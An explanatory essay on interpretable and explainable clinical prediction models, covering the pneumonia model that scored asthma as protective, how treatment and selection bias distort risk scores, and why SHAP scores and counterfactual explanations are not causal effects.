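The rules also make different people responsible for checking. The FDA reviews a drug's trials before the drug goes on sale. It does not review exempt software in advance, so doctors have to do some of the checking by examining the recommendation. An opaque system can still reach patients as a regulated device. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist's interpretation, after a prospective study of 900 patients in primary care. In the study, it identified 87% of patients with more than mild disease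 and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. Many other devices enter the market because they resemble an earlier product, which is a much weaker test than London's argument requires.

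## The pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective

The pneumonia model that London defended goes back to a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. Pneumonia killed about 11% of the hospital patients the researchers studied, but many of the others were at low risk and could have taken antibiotics at home, at far lower cost. The researchers wanted a model that would help doctors identify these low-risk patients.

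### Eight models with nearly equal accuracy

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 US hospitals. Each record showed whether the patient died and gave 46 other facts, such as age, heart rate, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained models on 9,847 of these records and tested them on the other 4,352. They used eight methods, including logistic regression (the standard statistical method), a neural network and a program that learned if-then rules.

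A doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know how many of the patients a model predicts will live actually die. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point at every cut-off the team compared. A future study would need at least 27,000 patients to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any of the other models.

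Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who had worked on the project, later studied the same records again with other researchers. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the neural networks were the most accurate models but that the project decided against using them on patients. The rule learner had produced a rule that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The networks had surely learned the same thing, and nobody could inspect them to see what else they had learned. They might, for example, have scored pregnancy as protective because pregnant women with pneumonia also receive extra care. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had made the same mistake about asthma, but a person could correct it by changing one number.

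The usual measure of the accuracy lost by this choice is the difference in AUC. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Caruana and colleagues report that the networks scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the 14,199 patients, but that on a second dataset the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

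The second pair of figures makes readable models look worse than they were. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reported these figures from a study of 2,287 patients that counted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. In the same test, the rule learner scored 0.85, which was not statistically significantly different from the best network's score. Logistic regression itself had scored 0.83 when trained on half as many patients.

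### One curve per feature

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model as accurate as a neural network that a doctor could still read. They used a generalized additive model, which works out a separate score for each feature and adds the scores up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Here p is the patient's probability of dying, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of death. The constant b is every patient's starting score. Each f is a function that the training algorithm fits to the data. In logistic regression every f has to be a straight line, but in an additive model it can be a curve.

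To predict a patient's risk, the model adds one value from each curve to a starting score. With a baseline risk of 10%, the starting score is −2.2. An age of 86 adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the other values are all zero, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. Anyone can see how much age and fever each added to the score.

Some features matter more in combination, so the researchers added ten graphs for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. This brought the total to 56 graphs, few enough for an expert to look through. The full model scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The researchers also tested two methods that combine many decision trees and are much harder to read, and the better of these scored 0.849.

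The curve for age is flat until 50, climbs steeply from 66 and levels off at around 90. The graph for asthma has two points, and the point for patients with asthma is lower.

### How treatment can reverse a risk

Caruana and colleagues explain that asthma patients who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

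The causal graph has an arrow from asthma to death, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A second arrow runs from asthma to intensive care, because doctors respond to that danger, and a third runs from intensive care to death, because the treatment prevents some deaths. Asthma therefore raises the risk of death directly and lowers it through intensive care. Intensive care is a step on the path from asthma to death, not a confounder, because it does not cause asthma.

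The second route can outweigh the first. Suppose, for example, that asthma doubles the risk of death whatever the treatment, and that intensive care cuts the risk to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

| | Risk of death without intensive care | Risk of death with intensive care | Share sent to intensive care | Deaths in the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with asthma | 20% | 5% | 90% | 6.5% |
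| Patients without asthma | 10% | 2.5% | 10% | 9.25% |

The last column averages the two risks, weighted by how many patients received each kind of care. For asthma that is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. A model trained only on the records will correctly predict that patients with asthma die less often than other patients. If a hospital used the model to choose whom to send home, and sent home 1,000 patients with asthma, 200 would die instead of 65.

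### Who noticed the problem, and how

The additive model displayed the asthma score but did not flag it as a problem. Caruana and colleagues recognised the problem because they knew that asthma makes breathing illnesses more dangerous and that hospitals treat patients with asthma urgently. None of the 46 features recorded treatment, so nobody could have found the explanation from the model or its data alone.

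The causes of other patterns in the same model are less certain. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating further before removing the scores. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second might occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the data.

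Experts scrutinize a risk curve less when it matches what they expect. The model predicted higher risk for patients with cancer, and Caruana and colleagues accept this readily because it fits what doctors know. But doctors may also treat pneumonia less aggressively in patients who are dying of cancer, which would also raise the predicted risk. An expert who looks only for surprises will miss treatment effects that match expectations.

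Researchers in the 1990s recognized the general danger before anyone examined a model's rules or curves. All 14,199 patients had been in hospital, so the records contained no information about what happens to people at home. Cooper and colleagues stated that they were assuming a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) stated the same assumption for the rule learner. The assumption probably failed for asthma. Knowing how the data came about was enough to predict this kind of error, and a readable model then helped find a specific case.

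### Caruana's repair and London's reply

Caruana (2017) argued in the slides for a talk that a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, is not safe to use because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* offers some independent support for distrusting a good score. It tested several models that estimate a patient's risk of dying and found that most failed to recognise critical health events.

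An additive model is easy to edit. An expert can delete the asthma graph, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without changing the other graphs.

London replied that the model needed no correction as a forecast of deaths under usual care, since treatment affects every patient's outcome, not just those of patients with asthma. Such a model could help find patients who are still at high risk despite standard care and might need more. Deciding who can safely stay out of hospital is a causal question, and London's rule that a model may be used only for tasks it has been tested on would rule out using this model to answer it. London also worries that when people can read a model's associations, they will be tempted to treat them as advice.

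London is right about what the model predicted. But the project was meant to help doctors decide where to treat people, so its builders cared about the causal question. London's rule would have barred all eight models, including the logistic regression with its corrected asthma score, from that use until a trial had tested them. The researchers would not have objected, since Cooper and colleagues wanted a trial that gave only some doctors access to the model and compared how the two groups' patients fared.

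Caruana's argument leaves out a weakness of editing. The expert knows that the asthma score should go up, but the records don't show by how much. In the invented example, setting it to zero would still understate the danger, because asthma doubles the risk for patients at home. Testing the edited model on the old records can't confirm the repair either. Patients with asthma died less often in those records, so the safer model would look less accurate. Part of the pattern may also remain in related features such as wheezing, because the curves depend on which other features the model includes, as Caruana and colleagues point out.

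London suggests instead that with fuller data on treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. The data would also need to include enough patients with asthma who did not go to intensive care but were about as ill as those who did. If doctors kept only the mildest cases out of intensive care, asthma would still look safe without it.

### The defence of interpretable models

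The philosopher Thomas Grote takes a more moderate position than Caruana. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), he treats opacity as a problem only where it gets in the way of a practical purpose, and he identifies two in medicine. Hospitals need to know whether a model will still work in a new setting, and doctors need to know when to overrule it.

Suppose a second hospital has fewer beds and sends only 30% of its patients with asthma to intensive care. With the same invented risks, 15.5% of them would die, and the model's figure of 6.5% would be far too low even as a prediction of risk under usual care. A doctor there would have a reason to ignore a patient's score if they could see that asthma had lowered it, but not if they saw only the total.

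Grote cites this kind of instability against the view that tested accuracy is enough, because a model's accuracy carries over to other hospitals less reliably than a drug's effect does. But Grote admits that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere. More varied training data might help a model do so, though privacy rules and the small size of medical datasets make that difficult.

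Others defend readable models on different grounds. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that post hoc explanations of opaque models can mislead, so developers should build models that people can understand directly. Boris Babic and colleagues argue that a fair system for deciding who gets care first must rely on medically meaningful features. Grote doubts that very simple models will be feasible for every task and prefers designs that combine a neural network with readable parts, such as a mammogram system that compares a new image with earlier cases, much as a radiologist would.

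A readable model also helps less when it has many features. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, with 3,956 features, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody can check thousands of curves as carefully as the first model's 56, so the researchers showed only the six that contributed most to each patient's risk. An error like the asthma score could easily be in a curve they didn't show.

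Doctors ended up with a simpler tool for pneumonia than any of these systems. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, used the 14,199 inpatients to derive a points score that sorts people into five risk classes. The score neither adds nor subtracts points for asthma. In a later controlled trial with 1,743 patients, a treatment plan built around the score reduced the use of hospital beds without making patients worse off. That result is much better evidence for sending people home than an AUC, and it did not require anyone to establish how asthma affects pneumonia patients.

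### Stating the treatment that a prediction assumes

Much of the disagreement between Caruana and London disappears if the model estimates risk under a specified treatment. Statisticians call this prediction under intervention. An ordinary model estimates P(Y|x), the risk for patients with features x under whatever care they received. Prediction under intervention estimates P(Y|do(a), x), their risk if doctors gave them treatment a.

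In the invented example, a patient with asthma has a 6.5% risk of death under usual care, 5% with intensive care and 20% without it. All three numbers are correct. A doctor can use the 6.5% figure to estimate how many deaths to expect on the ward, but needs the 20% figure when considering whether to send the patient home, because 6.5% would dangerously understate the risk.

A randomised trial would supply such estimates most reliably. But nobody could ethically send a random half of pneumonia patients home, since some would be seriously ill. Researchers therefore have to work from ordinary records, with a version of the formula for the effect of an intervention:

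P(Y|do(a), x) = Σ P(Y|a, x, s) × P(s|x)

Again, s must account for all confounding, including how ill the patient looked on arrival. The records must also include the treatment, and some patients of every kind must have received it. Even then, the formula identifies only the treatment's causal effect. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, note that the necessary assumptions usually hold for at most one variable in a model, so the scores for the other features remain associations.

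The 2005 pneumonia study shows how easy it is to miss this step. Unlike the earlier data, its data included people treated at home. The best network identified 394 of 686 test patients as safe to send home, and only five of them had a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following its recommendations could save about $1.5 billion a year. But doctors had treated only 280 of the 686 at home, so at least 114 of the network's 394 had been in hospital. The estimate assumed that these patients would have done just as well at home. The researchers acknowledged this and argued that the assumption was more reasonable for patients at very low risk. That argument only partly justifies it, because good treatment can itself make a recorded risk very low.

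A model can also do harm while remaining accurate. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues proved in 2025 that some prediction models become harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. In their hypothetical example, half of cancer patients with fast-growing tumours and 70% of those with slow-growing tumours survive for two years with radiotherapy. A model correctly predicts worse survival for the first group, and doctors stop giving them radiotherapy because it seems futile. If only 20% of them now survive, the model separates the two groups better than before, so a hospital that monitored its AUC would not detect the harm.

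The asthma model's failure would have been visible, because far more of the patients sent home on its predictions would have died than it predicted. But van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model's predicted percentages match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed those outcomes and has not helped anyone. Only a comparison of how patients fare with and without the model can show a benefit.

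### An artefact or a discovery?

The intensive-care explanation is widely repeated, but Caruana and colleagues give no figures and cite no study for it. Caruana had been a member of the project and was in a good position to know, and the explanation may well be right for those hospitals in the late 1980s. But later research has found the same pattern in places where intensive care explains it less well.

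*Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality* (2017) used US hospital records from 2012 for people with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. Healio's *Asthma protects against sepsis, sepsis-related mortality* (2017) reports that the researchers excluded anyone who had ever smoked. After statistical adjustment, those with asthma among more than 220,000 patients had 59% lower odds of dying in hospital. They also had 20% lower odds of going to intensive care, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality*. If intensive care explained their lower mortality, their odds of going there should have been higher.

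The researchers had expected the result because asthma keeps parts of the immune system active, and they thought this might help the body contain an infection before it spreads. Mice that lack the receptor for IL-17, an inflammatory signal, recruit fewer defensive cells and die more often in sepsis experiments.

Patients with asthma might also reach hospital in better condition. In *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia*, 139 of the 4,079 patients had asthma. They were nine years younger on average and less severely ill on arrival than the other patients, and they died about as often. More than half used inhaled steroids, compared with 17% of the others, which could also matter.

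In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, 21.6% of patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. All of them were already in intensive care, so admission to it cannot explain the gap. But these figures are not adjusted for other differences between the groups, and doctors may have admitted people with asthma earlier in their illness. *Impact of chronic respiratory diseases on re-intubation rate in critically ill patients* also found lower mortality with asthma, even after adjusting for age, and recommended more research into the reason.

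Missing information could also explain why asthma looked protective in the pneumonia records. The records use the same code for patients without asthma and patients whose notes never mention it. If staff were less likely to ask about asthma when a patient arrived unconscious or close to death, asthma would look protective even if neither treatment nor biology had anything to do with it.

Each of these explanations would produce the same low score for asthma, but the consequences for patients differ. If intensive care saved people with asthma, sending them home could kill them. If their immune systems protect them, some could safely go home, and researchers would have a lead for a new treatment. If the pattern comes from gaps in the notes, the score is useless to a doctor at a hospital that keeps more complete notes.

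Doctors questioned the asthma score because they already had a firm view of what asthma does to the lungs. For a poorly understood disease, they may have no such view, and then they can't tell a surprising score from an ordinary one. A feature that lowers the predicted risk could reflect how patients were treated or a protective process that nobody has described. To find out which, researchers need records of how ill patients were and what care they received, or an experiment that changes the suspected cause.

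## A simulated kidney-disease model: why feature scores are not causes

A doctor could read a score for every feature directly from the additive pneumonia model. A neural network or a large set of decision trees has no such scores, so researchers compute them after training, most often with SHAP. *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*, a review of cancer prediction, calls SHAP "by far the most widely adopted attribution technique" in medicine, but adds that this popularity is not evidence of causal validity.

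A ranked list of SHAP scores looks much like a list of causes. If insulin tops the list for a patient with kidney disease, the patient may well conclude that insulin is damaging their kidneys. Such a conclusion is often hard to disprove with real patients, so Carriero and colleagues simulated patients instead. They chose the causes of the disease in advance, trained a model on the simulated data, and compared its SHAP scores with those causes.

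### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates it with a shared taxi. Alice has a better passenger rating than Bob. If Alice orders the car, it costs $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob orders it, it costs $15, and adding Alice costs another $5. Alice's Shapley value is the average of the $10 and $5 she adds in the two cases, or $7.50. Bob's is $12.50, and together they cover the $20 fare.

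In a prediction model, the features replace the passengers and the prediction replaces the fare. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which features can be added. For feature i in a model with n features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of features that does not include i, |S| is the number of features in it, and the sum runs over every such set. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the expected prediction from adding i to S.

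*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example with only two features. A patient takes a blood glucose test for diabetes after eating breakfast, despite the doctor's request to skip it. In this simplified example, 15% of patients have diabetes, which raises the glucose reading by 40 points. Each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast raises it by 0.4 points. Breakfasts average 60 grams of carbohydrate, with a standard deviation of 25, and the reading also varies at random with a standard deviation of 10 points.

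Suppose the patient ate 80 grams at breakfast and has a reading of 140. Given the reading alone, the probability of diabetes is 61%. Taking the breakfast into account as well lowers it to 37%, because a large breakfast explains part of the high reading. Knowing only the breakfast leaves the probability at 15%, since one morning's meal is unrelated to whether someone has diabetes.

| Order | Change due to glucose | Change due to breakfast |
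| --- | --- | --- |
| Glucose first | 15% to 61% (+46 points) | 61% to 37% (−24 points) |
| Breakfast first | 15% to 37% (+22 points) | 15% to 15% (0 points) |
| Shapley value | +34 points | −12 points |

The scores add up (15 + 34 − 12 = 37). But breakfast has a negative score, and anyone who read that score as a causal effect would conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the Shapley value is the only attribution method with four particular properties. For example, the scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, and a feature that never changes the output scores zero. These properties make the scores fair in a mathematical sense, but none of them concerns the causes of the disease.

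They also leave open what it means for the model to lack a feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common answers. The conditional version averages over patients who share the values in S, as in the diabetes example. The "interventional" version fills in the missing features with values from other patients, whether or not the combination makes sense. Its name is unfortunate because the intervention is on the model's inputs, not on a patient. The two versions agree only when the features are independent.

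Other attribution methods involve different choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

SHAP scores can also mislead people about the model itself. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor using a heart-disease model. A 43-year-old patient has an age score of −0.22, while 53-year-olds score about zero. The doctor naturally infers that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. That would be true of an additive model, but in other models a change in age can also change the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise. The paper shows a case in which the age scores rise with age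 but the patient's predicted risk falls.

### Twenty thousand invented patients

Carriero and colleagues began with a causal graph for kidney disease. Smoking causes hypertension (high blood pressure), which causes kidney disease. Age also causes kidney disease, and both make people more likely to be in hospital. Diabetes causes kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which does not itself affect the kidneys.

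The researchers then imagined a hospital that wants to predict which of its patients have kidney disease. The hospital records each patient's age, smoking, blood pressure and insulin prescriptions, but not diabetes. The researchers used XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, to train a model on 20,000 simulated patients, then tested it on another 100,000. Its AUROC (called AUC in the pneumonia studies) was 0.80 and its predicted risks matched how often patients had the disease, so it was a good model by the usual standards.

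| Feature | Role in the simulation | SHAP result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insulin prescription | No effect on kidney disease | Most important, raises the predicted risk |
| Hypertension | Direct cause | Much more important than smoking |
| Age | Direct cause, raises the risk | Lowers the predicted risk |
| Smoking | Cause, by way of hypertension | Least important |

Smoking scores lowest because, in this simulation, it harms the kidneys only by raising blood pressure. Hypertension is therefore an intermediate, a step on the path from a cause to its effect. Once the model has the patient's blood pressure, smoking status doesn't improve its prediction. A patient who saw the ranking might see little point in quitting, although quitting would prevent some of the hypertension that damages kidneys. The low score also depends on the version of SHAP. The conditional version would give smoking a higher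 score, because smoking helps to predict the disease when blood pressure is missing.

Age has the wrong sign because the data include only people in hospital. Being in hospital is a collider, a common effect of age and kidney disease. Selecting people by a collider can create an association between its causes or reverse an existing one. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 young people and 60 of every 1,000 old people have kidney disease, and that everyone with the disease goes to hospital. Suppose also that 2% of young people without the disease and 20% of old people without it are in hospital for other reasons.

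The hospital then has about 40 young patients, half of them with kidney disease, and 248 old patients, 24% of them with it. In the whole population, old people are three times as likely as young people to have the disease, but among the hospital's patients they are only half as likely. Similarly, the glucose reading is the collider in the breakfast example. Among people with a reading of 140, those who ate breakfast are less likely to have diabetes.

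Carriero and colleagues point out that the negative score for age accurately describes these patients and could be worth keeping in a model for similar hospitals. This complicates Caruana's advice to correct implausible scores, because a doctor who changed the age score would make the hospital's predictions worse. The same score would be dangerous in a screening programme for the general public, where the people who most needed tests would be less likely to get them.

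Insulin scores highest because of a confounder, diabetes, which is missing from the records. An insulin prescription is a good sign that a patient has diabetes. If the hospital had recorded diabetes, insulin would probably have scored much lower. Taking patients off insulin would not prevent kidney disease, and it could kill some of them.

The researchers chose this graph to produce misleading scores, so the simulation doesn't show how often real scores are misleading. But nothing in the graph is unusual. Hospitals collect data on the people they admit, and their records are often incomplete. It is easy to work out why the scores are misleading when there are only four features and the graph is known. This is harder with a real model, which may have hundreds of features and no complete graph to compare them with.

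Published research on kidney disease does little to fill that gap. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of AI for the disease. Only 16 reported using an explanation method, and seven of those used SHAP. The review found that researchers rarely checked whether the explanations were meaningful or useful to doctors.

### Readable models and the "Table 2 fallacy"

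SHAP only approximates some models, but a better approximation would not have helped here, because the scores for smoking, age and insulin describe associations the model learned. A model that people can read directly would have learned the same ones.

The best model for the breakfast example is simple enough to write on one line:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × breakfast − 43.7

This formula is fully visible and gives the correct probability of diabetes for every patient. Its coefficient for carbohydrate eaten at breakfast is negative, so at a given glucose reading, the odds of diabetes are 80% lower with each additional 10 grams.

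Epidemiologists call a version of this mistake the "Table 2 fallacy", a term Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland introduced in 2013. The second table of a medical paper often lists the coefficients of a regression model, one per variable. Readers tend to take each coefficient as the effect of its variable, but the coefficients don't all have the same interpretation.

In such a table for the kidney data, the row for smoking would compare smokers with non-smokers who have the same blood pressure, and in the simulation it would show almost no difference. A doctor advising a smoker needs the whole effect of smoking, and to estimate that, a researcher has to leave blood pressure out of the model. The researcher needs a second regression to estimate the effect of blood pressure in real patients, and it has to include smoking, because smoking can also damage kidneys in ways that don't involve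 blood pressure.

### "With lower cholesterol your risk would fall"

Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the patient's data that would change the model's output, so they sound even more like advice than SHAP scores do.

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, showed such statements to ten cardiologists and internists in a pilot study. Each clinician looked at three anonymised heart cases in a half-hour session. One statement was "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". On average, the clinicians rated this kind of explanation 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness. One said it "provides actionable guidance for patient counseling", and another said, "I can tell the patient what to change".

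Lowering cholesterol is good advice for many patients. Large trials show that reducing LDL cholesterol by about that much with statins prevents roughly a fifth of heart attacks and strokes. But the 15% in the statement came from models trained on records of who already had heart disease, not from a trial that lowered those patients' cholesterol. The researchers asked the clinicians how useful the statements were, but not whether they were true.

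The same method applied to the simulated kidney model would produce the statement "without insulin, your predicted risk would be lower". This correctly describes the model's prediction, but it would be terrible advice for a patient. The clinicians could recognise cholesterol as a sensible target because they already knew about the trials.

A counterfactual explanation may also describe a situation that cannot arise, because it changes one input and holds the others fixed, even when changing that input in the body would change the others too. In the breakfast example, the model's prediction for a reading of 140 falls from 37% to 2% if the breakfast grows from 80 to 100 grams. But a patient who ate another 20 grams would have a reading of 148, and the prediction would still be 37%.

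Günther and colleagues raise another problem with the example of a bank customer who could get a loan by saving another $10,000. By the time the customer has saved that much, they are also two years older, and the model may treat the new application differently. Patients who spend two years changing their diet face the same uncertainty. Günther and colleagues propose that developers attach an "explanation card" with the range within which a counterfactual holds and the other changes that would invalidate it. Patients could learn more about the model from such a card, but a change in the prediction would still not mean a change in their health.

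### Adding causal knowledge to Shapley values

Several groups have tried to fix Shapley values by adding causal knowledge. Asymmetric Shapley values, from 2020, use only the feature orders in which causes come before their effects, instead of counting all orders equally. In the kidney example, smoking would always come before hypertension and would get credit for the risk it causes through hypertension. The method works with a partial causal ordering, so researchers don't need to know every causal link.

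Causal Shapley values, also from 2020, change how the calculation fills in missing features. When the calculation sets a patient's smoking status, it also adjusts blood pressure to the level that smoking would produce. The method can then separate a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal SHAP* that the method requires the complete causal graph.

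Both methods still explain the model, and *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) states that "the target remains a model output". The kidney model relies heavily on insulin prescriptions, so an accurate explanation of its output must give insulin a high score, no matter how much the researchers know about the causes of hypertension.

Ng and colleagues designed Causal SHAP to give a score of zero to features that do not cause the disease. They try to learn the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables. It deletes a link if the two variables become independent once others are held fixed, and then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. A second algorithm estimates how strong each effect is, and Causal SHAP uses these estimates to weight the scores.

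One test simulated people whose smoking and stress raised both their risk of lung cancer and the amount of coffee they drank. A standard version of SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, compared with 3.24 for smoking. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of zero, because coffee and cancer have no link once smoking and stress are held fixed.

The PC algorithm worked because the data included smoking and stress. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes no hidden variable affects the others. The kidney simulation breaks that assumption because diabetes is not recorded. No recorded variable can then account for the link between insulin and kidney disease, so the algorithm would keep that link and might well treat insulin as a cause.

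Causal SHAP's results on real patients provide little evidence about whether it finds causes. Ng and colleagues used data on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer, and fed features to a model in the order each method ranked them. Causal SHAP had the highest AUROC on both datasets, but beat the next best method by only 0.0005 and 0.0008. Those gaps are far smaller than the variation between runs. A method also does well on this test by ranking good predictors first, and a good predictor need not be a cause.

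However, if the model did use coffee to predict cancer, an engineer who saw a score of zero for coffee would not find out. Causal SHAP then rescales the remaining scores so that they add up to the prediction, which makes the explanation look complete. When a model relies on a non-causal association, an accurate description of the model has to differ from an accurate description of the disease.

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley makes a narrower correction. It measures how informative each feature is about the disease, but treats the other features as if someone had set them by intervention. In the breakfast example, setting the glucose reading artificially would break its link to both diabetes and breakfast. Breakfast therefore scores zero, while glucose keeps its 34 points. The scores no longer add up to the predicted 37% because they no longer explain the prediction.

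In a more realistic simulation, Martin and Haufe predicted type 2 diabetes from body mass index (BMI) and two measures of blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look protective because, at a given blood sugar level, a high BMI explains some of that level and so makes diabetes less likely. cc-Shapley correctly counted a high BMI towards diabetes.

This removes the bias that comes from combining features, but the scores are still not causal effects. Glucose scores 34 points because diabetes raises it, but lowering the reading would not cure the patient. A related method, do-Shapley, also intervenes on the feature itself, and scores both glucose and breakfast at zero because neither causes diabetes in this example. A doctor needs the earlier scores to make a diagnosis and the do-Shapley scores to find something to treat.

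The method also would not correct the kidney model's scores. Insulin would keep its high score because it really is associated with the disease. Age would keep its negative score because the bias comes from who is in the data, not from the other features. Martin and Haufe state that cc-Shapley requires a known causal graph and no hidden confounders.

That requirement is hardest to meet where people most want an explanation. Suppose a model for depression gives poor sleep a high score. Poor sleep may help cause depression, depression may disturb sleep, or chronic pain may cause both. Each possibility has a different graph, which can give poor sleep a different causal score. With data on sleep and depression alone, the PC algorithm cannot determine the direction of the arrow, because both directions fit equally well. A researcher who picks one graph has assumed part of what the explanation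 was supposed to show.

Researchers could calculate the scores under every plausible graph and report only the conclusions that hold under all of them. Ng and colleagues list something similar as future work. This would reflect the uncertainty about the graph better than a single ranking does, but it might leave little to report for a poorly understood disease.

### Causes of the output

A causal explanation of the model itself does not require such a graph, because researchers can freely change a model's inputs and observe the result, which they cannot do with patients. ReX, a tool for image classifiers, uses this approach to search for a part of the image that is sufficient for the model's classification, meaning that the model would give the same answer from that part alone.

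CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British research hub on causality in healthcare, shows two brain scans that a model correctly classified as showing a tumour. The region that ReX found largely overlaps with the tumour in one scan, but is the patient's eyeball in the other. The eyeball caused the classification but not the cancer. CHAI says that this fault is common in brain-imaging models and led developers to remove eyes and skulls from scans before training.

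ReX therefore provides a causal claim that researchers can test, which a SHAP score does not. But like a heatmap, it explains only the classifier, so seeing a tumour highlighted doesn't help a doctor understand why it grew.

### Are post hoc explanations worth having?

Some critics would keep post hoc explanations out of the clinic altogether. Babic, Gerke and colleagues made this case in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). The explaining method is trained to imitate the opaque model's outputs, but it cannot do so perfectly. If it could, it could replace the model. Its explanation is a rationalisation that may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. A doctor who accepts it gains what they call "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how the system works.

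They add that a tiny change to an image can produce a very different explanation, and that a plausible story can make doctors overconfident. They think regulators should ask for clinical trials of higher-risk systems instead of explanations. They make an exception for decisions about scarce resources, such as who gets a dialysis machine. For these decisions, they want a model that people can read from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because patients are entitled to know the rules.

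*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, *Hastings Center Report*, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors' accounts of their own reasoning are often inaccurate too. The paper cites an experiment in which heatmaps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions, helping them to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people to predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

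Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations sometimes make people rely too much on AI. They suggest safeguards such as having doctors record their own judgement before seeing the system's. They argue that no single technique could solve the problem of opaque models, and they also want training for doctors and continued monitoring.

The defenders have the stronger argument about usefulness, since an approximation that helps radiologists catch errors is worth having even if it doesn't match the model exactly. They also say that doctors who can predict a system's outputs have some causal understanding of that system and can explain their reasoning better to patients. But the kidney simulation shows that this understanding may do little to help the patient. A doctor could predict perfectly that an insulin prescription will raise the score and still be completely wrong about what insulin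 does to kidneys. Replacing SHAP with a readable model would answer Babic and colleagues' objection, but the doctor could still make the same mistake.

In their 2026 article, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu propose asking for justification instead of explanation. They distinguish the reasons that produced a decision from the reasons that make it a good one. An appeal judge reviews the arguments in a ruling, not the first judge's private motives. Similarly, a patient placed low on a kidney transplant list deserves to hear why the ranking is fair, which a SHAP plot cannot establish.

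This distinction helps with transplant lists, but a doctor giving advice still needs causal knowledge. Doctors are right to recommend statins because there is evidence that statins prevent heart attacks. If the only support for a recommendation is a change in a model's prediction, the doctor has no such evidence, however fair or accurate the model is.

Babic and colleagues accept that post hoc approximations can suggest hypotheses to test, and Carriero and colleagues, in the other camp, list the same use. A researcher who saw insulin at the top of the kidney model's scores should ask why doctors prescribed it, and would soon discover that the records did not include diabetes.

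## A diagnosis program that reasons from diseases to symptoms

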